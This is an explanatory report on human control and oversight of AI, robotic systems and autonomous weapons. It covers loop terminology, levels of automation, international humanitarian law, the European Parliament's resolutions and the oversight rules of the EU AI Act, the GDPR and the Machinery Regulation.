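# Human control over AI and robotic systems: what it requires and whether it works

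## What human control of a machine can mean

People have control over an AI or robotic system when they can decide what it does, change or stop it, and answer for the result. This applies to weapons and to civilian systems, such as self-driving cars and software that ranks applicants for benefits. In 2017 the European Parliament called for humans to keep control over intelligent machines at all times. In the debate on weapons, the usual term is "meaningful human control", which means enough control to steer the outcome and to make someone answerable for it.

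The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, followed the first diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. According to its *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), government experts broadly agreed early on that people must retain control over weapons and the use of force, whether they called that control "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". They were less clear about what that control consists of, partly because the word "control" covers several quite different arrangements.

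### Four moments of control

Take a drone that guards a fenced warehouse yard at night. It flies a route and uses a heat camera to look for people. When it finds someone, it follows them with a floodlight and sounds an alarm. People can control this drone at four moments.

The owner can set limits before the flight. The drone stays inside the fence, flies only between ten at night and six in the morning, ignores anything smaller than a person and lands after thirty minutes. These limits still hold if the radio link fails, and one person can set them for a hundred drones. But they cover only what the owner foresaw, which may not include an ambulance crew coming through the gate at two in the morning.

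During the flight, a guard can approve each action. The drone finds a figure, sends a picture and hovers until the guard presses a key. The guard may well recognise the ambulance crew. But the drone can act only as fast as the guard does, and one guard can supervise only a few drones.

The guard can also just watch the drone and stop it if necessary. In that case the drone turns on the light and the alarm by itself, and the guard cancels them after seeing a paramedic's uniform. One guard can cover more drones this way, as long as few of them need attention at once.

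After the flight, a manager can review what happened, find that the drone has chased the cleaners three nights in a row, and change the settings. Review comes too late to protect the cleaners on those nights, but it corrects later flights and helps establish who made the mistake. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), calls for a record of every time an operator overrode the system, an audit of a fixed share of all decisions (10 per cent, for example), and an inquiry into root causes after a failure.

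Engineers and lawyers use three terms for the human role while a machine is running. A person *in the loop* approves each action. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene. A person *out of the loop* does neither. The terms apply to single functions as well as to whole machines. The guard may be in the loop for the alarm but out of the loop for the steering, which the drone handles alone. In 2019, an expert group of the European Commission issued ethics guidelines that add a broader role, *human-in-command*, for whoever decides whether and when to use the system. The law firm Kramer Levin describes in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command as different degrees of oversight.

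People who are out of the loop can still have some control over a machine if they set limits beforehand or review the results. Experts disagree about how far these measures can replace a person at the moment of action, especially for weapons. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control in use, and that autonomous systems may therefore have to run at human speed. Others count design and planning as forms of control in their own right.

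### Levels of automation

Engineers also use a finer scale, which distinguishes ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts without human intervention. The US Federal Aviation Administration lists all ten levels in plain words in *Automation* (2003), a chapter in one of its design standards.

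Levels 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale, matter most here. At level 5 the system acts only once the user approves, so the guard is in the loop. At level 6 the user has a limited time to veto the action before the system goes ahead. The drone might sound its alarm in ten seconds unless the guard cancels, which puts the guard on the loop. If the guard does nothing, perhaps having dozed off, the alarm stays silent at level 5 but sounds at level 6. From level 7 upwards the drone acts first, and the levels differ only in whether and when it informs anyone.

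However, a single number for a whole machine can mislead. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a machine's work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The guard drone might gather and analyse images almost entirely by itself while a person makes every decision about what to do next. The researchers wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought this choice was important because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. The guard who used to walk the yard now watches a screen, which requires different skills.

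Neither version of the scale specifies how much automation is too much. The FAA's rule of thumb is that when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk, the machine should do no more than suggest a preferred action. The ICRC similarly concludes from civilian robotics that the need for direct human control grows as the task and surroundings become more complex.

### Who holds the control

Other people besides the guard have power over the drone. A manager decides whether to fly it, how many screens each guard must watch, and whether a guard may ground the whole fleet. In an army, the commander has this role. Earlier, a designer chose the camera, wrote the software's test for "person", and decided whether the drone would have a cancel command. A legislature can require training for guards or ban drones from following people.

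These people act at different times. Legislatures and designers work almost entirely through limits set beforehand, operators through approval and supervision, and managers through planning and review. The claim that "a human remains in control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is in control and when. It may also be true of only some of these people. For example, a law may require an overseer, but a manager may then give that overseer sixty screens, too many to supervise properly.

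Designers cannot rely on operators to make up for problems in a system's design. The EDPS considers a system poorly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says nobody should put it into service until its makers have dealt with the risk.

### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

Suppose now that the drone belongs to an army, carries an explosive charge, and strikes any vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored description. It is then an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The definition is based on the weapon's *critical functions*, which are identifying, selecting and engaging targets. An ICRC statement quoted in Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots* contains much the same criterion, "autonomy in the critical functions of selecting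 and attacking targets".

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as striking without a person choosing the particular target. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it applies force when the readings fit a generalised "target profile". The person who activated it probably will not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

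The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI. A landmine that explodes under a passing vehicle is a rudimentary example, and the definition also includes the close-in defence systems now in military use. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) uses "autonomy" more narrowly, for AI-driven systems only, and calls machines that follow fixed rules "automated", so a mine would count as automated rather than autonomous.

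The definition excludes a missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person, because the missile's autonomy lies in navigation. It also excludes software that recommends targets to an officer. The ICRC treats such *decision-support systems* as a separate application of military AI, with risks of their own. An autonomous weapon needs no human intervention to strike, but it may permit intervention, so it is not necessarily out of the loop. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all current systems in real time and can step in.

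Any weapon must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in the debate.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Trucks of the same shape carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it.

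*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether an attack is proportionate can change within hours. A strike on a radar station beside a road may be lawful at three in the morning but unlawful at noon, when the road is full of buses.

*Precautions* are the steps attackers must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians. They include checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Suppose a commander can choose between a weapon that strikes too fast for anyone to stop and one that a person can still call back if a school bus appears. On the ICRC's reading, the rule may require the commander to choose the second. Instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves.

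All three rules require a judgement about particular circumstances, and the ICRC holds that people must make it. A soldier with a rifle judges the target in front of them. As the ICRC sees it, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the commander must judge at that point every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation. This moves much of the legal burden to the first of the four moments. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, and states also disagree about which limits on these weapons follow from the existing rules.

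### A stop button and the power to use it

Debates about control often focus on whether a person has a means of calling off an attack. The ICRC (2019) told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that supervision by a person on the loop, able to intervene and deactivate the weapon, was an "absolute minimum", and that the design must allow meaningful and timely intervention. A person can have a stop button and still be unable to stop the machine in any useful sense. The guard in the warehouse also needs to know what the drone is doing and why it is wrong, needs a few seconds to act, and needs an employer who will accept the decision.

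Outside the military, the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. First, the system must give operators a means to intervene. A stop button meets this condition but none of the others. Second, operators must have the information to evaluate the system's decisions. Third, they must have agency, meaning real freedom to override the system. Fourth, their intentions must fit the task, and this condition is not met when, for instance, an employer rewards them for speed alone.

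Poland's public employment service shows how people can have authority over a machine without the other conditions for control. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Client advisers were in the loop, with formal authority to change the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

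People may defer to the machine even when they have time and authority. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong. The FAA distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of omission, the guard overlooks an intruder because the drone raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the guard sends a patrol because the drone reported a man, although the picture plainly shows a fox. If a person accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the decision equivalent to an automated one, even if a person signs it.

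The EDPS's checklist turns these points into working conditions. Under the checklist, each shift should have a maximum workload, and operators should do no other task while they supervise. Managers should measure operators' reaction times and occasionally plant errors to see whether anyone notices. Operators should also have a formal right to halt the entire system if they suspect a wider fault, without fear of reprisal. The EDPS presents the checklist as an aid to self-assessment, not as a test of legal compliance.

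### Where the positions part

Four positions on what control requires draw on these distinctions. Supporters of a new treaty want a binding rule that weapons stay under meaningful human control. Several governments say that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of control. Some philosophers and engineers think control depends more on the design of the whole system, including the organisation around the machine, than on the operator. Sceptics of human oversight argue that supervisors fail too often for laws to rely on them.

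The disagreements are partly about facts and partly about principle. They concern whether supervisors catch a machine's errors, and whether humans can keep control when machines act faster than people can follow or in greater numbers than people can watch. They also concern who is accountable for harm, and whether states could write a requirement of human control into a treaty and then verify that others were keeping it.

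## The European Parliament's requirement of human control at all times, and the EU law that followed

The European Parliament is the EU's elected chamber. It passes laws jointly with the Council, which represents the national governments, but in nearly all cases only the European Commission can propose a law. The Parliament can also adopt resolutions by itself, which state a political position but are not legally binding. Between 2017 and 2026 it adopted five to ask for human control over AI and robots, and EU law now requires part of what it asked for.

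### Five resolutions

The European Parliament adopted its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February of that year. Members called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This is one of a set of principles for civil uses, which also includes a wish that robots should complement people rather than replace them. The Parliament's press service gave the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but an official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

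Members did not define control or argue for it separately, but other parts of the text show what worried them. A robot that learns from its own experience is to some degree unpredictable, and an accident victim may be unable to identify anyone who has to pay compensation. Automated decision-making also affects the final decisions of businesses, courts and public authorities, so members wanted designers to build in "the possibility of human control and verification".

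The Parliament said that a human surgeon should always do the initial planning for robotic surgery and make the final decision to go ahead. Members were concerned about how long a driver needs to react when a self-driving car unexpectedly hands back control, and they asked for realistic figures. They also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records what the robots do and the logic behind it.

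The annex to the resolution contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, which treats reversibility as a condition of control. Under the code, users should be able to undo the last action, or a series of actions, and return to the point before things went wrong. The better-known kill switch is a qualified recommendation in a separate model licence, under which designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as reasonable design objectives allow.

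Weapons hardly feature in the 2017 text. On 12 September 2018, the European Parliament adopted its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Parliament asked EU governments to agree on a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, and to do so before a meeting that November of the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum for the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Members argued that people are central to any decision to kill, and that these weapons could malfunction because of badly written code or an enemy's cyber-attack. They believed that EU forces had no such weapons at the time. They also cited a 2017 open letter in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies urged the UN to prevent an arms race.

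The third resolution, of 20 October 2020, dealt with the ethics of AI and passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Members attached a complete draft regulation, which would have required anyone who developed or used high-risk AI to guarantee full human oversight at any time and to make sure that people could regain full control when needed by altering or halting the system. This requirement was narrower than the 2017 demand because it covered only high-risk AI. It was also more exact because it distinguished overseeing a system from regaining control of it.

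On 20 January 2021 the Parliament extended the idea to military as well as civil AI. According to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*, members wanted somebody to have "the means to correct, halt or disable" a system at all times, in case it behaved in unforeseen ways, came under cyber-attack or fell into the wrong hands. They called this meaningful human control. They also wanted the person responsible for each decision to be identifiable. The vote was 364 to 274 with 52 abstentions, much closer than the earlier ones, although the legal affairs committee had backed its draft by 16 votes to 4. The committee's reason for its position on weapons, as summed up in the Parliament's press release on that stage, *Artificial Intelligence*, was that "it must be humans that decide between life and death".

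The two resolutions on weapons use the term LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) inconsistently. In 2018 members defined LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. In 2021 they repeated their call for a ban on "killer robots" but also accepted LAWS as a last resort, lawful only under strict human control, which is impossible for weapons that meet the 2018 definition.

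The most recent resolution, passed on 12 November 2026 by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, is about AI in the EU's own institutions and in democratic life. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), members want the institutions' use of AI to remain subject to human oversight. They also oppose any use of AI that would replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. This second position reserves political decisions for people, which goes further than letting them correct a machine's decisions afterwards.

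### What "at all times" can require

The European Parliament can hardly have meant that somebody must supervise every machine for as long as it runs, though control at all times could literally mean that. In the same resolution, it defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence", and it expected such robots to bring benefits in transport, medical care and farming. A robot cannot act independently of outside control while a person controls its every action. The passage on surgery also refers to the surgeon's control at two moments, the planning and the final decision, and the passage on cars describes a driver who takes over only when something unplanned happens.

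The 2021 wording suggests a more workable reading, in which somebody must be able to correct, halt or disable the system at any moment, but nobody has to watch it constantly. This would take far fewer people than constant supervision, since one technician could be able to intervene in thousands of robot lawnmowers.

But such a power still depends on some monitoring, by people or by alarms, and on a fallback for when the radio link fails. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a car halts in the fast lane. In its 2017 resolution, the Parliament warned that hacking or switching off a device inside a patient's body could endanger the patient's life. An easily accessible kill switch on such a device is therefore a hazard, and it matters a great deal who may use it. Finally, an employer can reconsider an applicant it rejected by mistake, but some actions, such as a missile strike, cannot be reversed.

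The 2020 draft regulation combined the two readings for high-risk systems. It would have required oversight at any time and a way to regain control when needed. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, takes a similar approach in more cautious language.

### From resolutions to the AI Act

Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons. The Parliament used this procedure in 2017 and 2020. In 2017 it asked for a directive on civil liability for robots, but its recommendations for that directive did not include the sentence about control at all times. Members did ask the Commission to take the annexed charter into account, including its provision on kill switches.

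The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies directly in every member state. The Act requires what it calls *human oversight*, but only for *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI used for purposes listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The second is AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. A robot vacuum cleaner or a chatbot that plans holidays normally falls outside both groups, in which case the Act doesn't require anyone to oversee it.

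Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, to design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a hospital), or do both.

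The provider must then supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
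- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last of these is the closest EU law comes to a general kill switch, and the words "safe state" address the case of the car in the fast lane. All five, however, apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they are abilities that the overseer may or may not use. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve the system's decisions, so having a person on the loop is usually enough. A system may decide thousands of cases by itself, provided that somebody can monitor it, reverse its results and stop it. A provider might meet the duty on automation bias with a clear warning and good training material, even if overseers keep deferring to the machine. A later section describes experiments that test whether overseers' awareness of the bias is enough.

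A stricter rule puts people in the loop for remote biometric identification, which means working out who somebody is by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), as reprinted by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, the deployer may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a fan to a list of banned supporters, two people must check the match before the guards turn the fan away. The Act's preamble makes this fairly easy to organise, because both people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic record of their separate checks may be sufficient.

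The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, and a false match can lead them to arrest the wrong person. The exception may therefore remove the check in many of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a risk. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Deployers must tell people if a system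 on the Act's list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Together the two articles cover much of what the EDPS considers necessary for effective oversight: a means to intervene, information about the system, and authority. But the Act does not set a maximum workload for overseers or specifically protect them from a manager who resents their overrides.

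### Decisions that only look human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is stricter about decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

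Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer decides. For a decision to count as human, the person must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving such a score, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be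 a gap in applicants' protection. Article 22 would not apply to the agency because it did not formally decide, and the lender usually could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

After this ruling, courts must consider how much weight people give the score in practice, not just whether a human signed off at the end. This test is more demanding than Article 14 of the AI Act, which is mainly about what overseers are able to do. But it covers only decisions about individuals that involve their personal data, so it offers little protection to someone standing next to an industrial robot.

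### An AI that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain advertises 40 jobs and receives 2,000 applications. A software tool scores each applicant, proposes the top 200 for interviews and drafts rejection letters for the other 1,800. One recruiter is responsible for overseeing the tool. Employment is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, according to *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026), a news item from SCL, a British society for technology law. The chain is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

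The recruiter must know what the score means and where it tends to go wrong. The provider's instructions have to describe the tool's accuracy and its known limitations. If, for example, the developers trained the tool on the chain's past hiring decisions, it may give low scores to parents who took several years out of work. She also needs some indication of what lowered a particular applicant's score, so that she can assess the reasons for it and not just the number.

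She must then be able to do something about it, so the software has to let her reopen an application, move someone onto the interview list or set the whole ranking aside. If she stops the tool halfway through, a safe state would mean that no rejection letters go out. She also needs time. At five minutes each, the 1,800 rejected applications would take her 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. Checking a random tenth of them would take 15 hours and might reveal a pattern, such as low scores for parents, but it would miss most individual mistakes. If she reads only the 200 applications that the tool recommends, she won't see anyone it wrongly rejected.

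Finally, she must be free to disagree with the tool. She has little real authority if her manager wants a written justification for every override but none for accepting the tool's choice, or expects the final list by the evening. Some advisers in Poland's job centres were in a similar position. A regulator could argue that such an employer has not given the overseer the authority and support that Article 26 requires. But the Act does not specify how much time is enough, so the argument would depend on the details of each case.

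The chain also has to consider the GDPR. If the tool sends the rejection letters by itself, the rejections are solely automated decisions. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such decisions. The chain would need to rely on one of the three exceptions. The legal position is probably the same if the recruiter merely clicks "approve all". The software company might have obligations of its own, because under the Court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a score that employers draw on strongly may itself be a decision. But that case was about credit, and applying its reasoning to recruitment would extend it.

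### Machines that change their own behaviour

Factory robots, driverless forklift trucks and similar machines come under the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, whose control software can change as they learn. For example, the manufacturer of a forklift truck that learns faster routes through a warehouse must design it to stay within its defined task and area of movement, whatever it learns. The truck must be able to record data about its safety software's decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the truck so that it remains safe.

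Here the Parliament's 2017 phrase appears in binding law, where it refers to a standing power to correct the machine. The regulation also provides for supervision of autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor, who may be at a distance, receives information about the machine's movements and any danger, and can start it, stop it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this supervisory function is active. The law comes closer to requiring constant supervision of these machines, although one person could presumably supervise several.

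The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act to make it easier to apply. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, points out that the existing health and safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime.

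The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14, but need not reflect Article 26. A factory owner may therefore have no duty under either law to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. EU workplace safety rules require employers to train people who use machines, but training is only one of Article 26's requirements.

### Military AI and the European Defence Fund

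Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems, including weapons, that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates them. The main reasons given in the preamble are that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so if a police force starts using a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The Parliament's 2021 resolution had asked for meaningful human control over both civil and military AI, but the Act regulates only civil uses.

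The Parliament had more success in restricting EU funding. Since 2021, the rules of the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, have barred it from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. The Parliament had already signalled in a 2018 resolution that it would take a similar position on EU defence programmes, including the future fund.

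The exclusion is narrow, though. It covers only weapons that lack the *possibility* of human control, so a project may qualify if its design allows a person to take control, even if an army later uses the weapon without anyone doing so. It is also limited to strikes against humans, which leaves room for a weapon that seeks out radar stations, and arguably for one that seeks out tanks, although tanks have people inside them. The fund can still support early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures, and member states can use their own money to develop the weapons it excludes.

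In September 2026 the Parliament adopted a package of laws to strengthen the defence industry. According to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a bulletin from the Parliament's research service, the package further simplifies how the fund operates. The bulletin mentions no change to the exclusion.

### The postponement of 2026

Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list, and a year later for AI in products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates. They said that the technical standards companies need to comply with the rules were late, and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The resulting timetable spans more than a decade.

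| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| Defence Fund exclusion | 2021 |
| Machinery Regulation, including its present rules on self-evolving machines | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
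| AI Act, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 2(3), 14 and 26, nor do they change Article 22 of the GDPR. In a separate bill of November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so one early sale also exempts later copies. If the software company in the example sells one copy of its screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers for years, and neither the company nor its customers will have to comply with Articles 14 and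 26. Software rarely stays the same for long, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make a tool easier to oversee.

Some of the other amendments also affect overseers. All providers and deployers of AI, whether high-risk or not, used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule in Article 26 still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems. For some products, the Commission can limit how Article 14 applies where other EU safety law offers at least equal protection. The Commission must now also issue guidelines on Article 26 as well as on the design rules, which could help overseers by specifying how much time and support they need.

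The Parliament itself voted for the postponement. It approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus*, a notice to members from the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the Parliament presented the amendments as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

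### What the Parliament asked for and did not get

In 2017 the Parliament wanted human control over intelligent machines in general. The AI Act requires oversight only of high-risk systems, and it more often requires that people be able to intervene than that they make the decision. For example, the Parliament wanted a surgeon always to make the final decision to carry out a treatment. Article 14 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk surgical robot to enable someone to oversee and stop it, but does not reserve that decision for the surgeon. In 2021 members also insisted that AI must not replace people in making court judgements. The Act's preamble says that final decisions in court must remain a human activity, but a preamble only helps to interpret a law and creates no duty by itself.

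The Parliament also failed to get some of the institutions it suggested. In its 2017 resolution, it asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, and called for an EU register of advanced robots where necessary. The EU now has an AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and a database of certain high-risk AI systems, but no general register of robots. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU did not adopt the resolution's most controversial idea either, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which the Parliament had only asked the Commission to explore.

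On weapons, the Parliament wanted the EU to agree a common position in time for the CCW meeting of November 2018, and it wanted negotiations on a ban. More than two years later it was still calling for both, according to its summary of the 2021 resolution. The Defence Fund's exclusion limits what the EU pays for, but no EU law requires a member state's armed forces to keep their weapons under meaningful human control.

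## The case for a binding rule that weapons stay under meaningful human control

Supporters of a binding treaty include the ICRC, the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began its work in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* reports that at an early UN meeting, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly asked states to agree on binding rules by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

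### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) criticises British policy, which then rested on two statements that were hard to reconcile. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if its control system properly assessed the principles of the law of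 war.

Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. It added the word "meaningful" to exclude such minimal control, and asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

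The idea spread quickly. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, told the Human Rights Council that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war". IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Britain was the only one of 26 nations to consider existing law sufficient. By May 2014, when the parties to the CCW held their first talks on the subject, meaningful human control was a major theme, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015).

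### What makes control meaningful

Article 36 (2016) derives the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, has no real control. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the second premise with someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, that person is firing it without deciding anything.

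It is harder to say how much more control people need. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group founded by academics, proposed a strict standard under which commanders would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre, then analysts at an American think tank, objected that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. In their view, a definition that rules out most accepted weapons is little help in understanding what autonomy changes.

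They looked instead at how armed forces control their weapons today, and arrived at three components:

- people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful
- designers build and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively

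By this standard, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though all the pilot's information comes from sensors and computers. So does the crew of a ship whose guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because the crew decides when to activate the system, supervises it and can turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre don't call for a treaty, and they leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or a way to ensure that armed forces obey the existing ones.

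Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, propose a longer list of requirements. Moyes is the managing partner of Article 36. They want technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and that limits the damage when it breaks. Users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context. People must act while that information is still current and have a way to intervene in time. They must also face consequences for what they do or fail to do. Roff and Moyes think designers, commanders and systems of accountability all contribute to control, before, during and after the fighting. But someone at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out particular attacks, must control those attacks, because a general does not control them just by approving the whole campaign.

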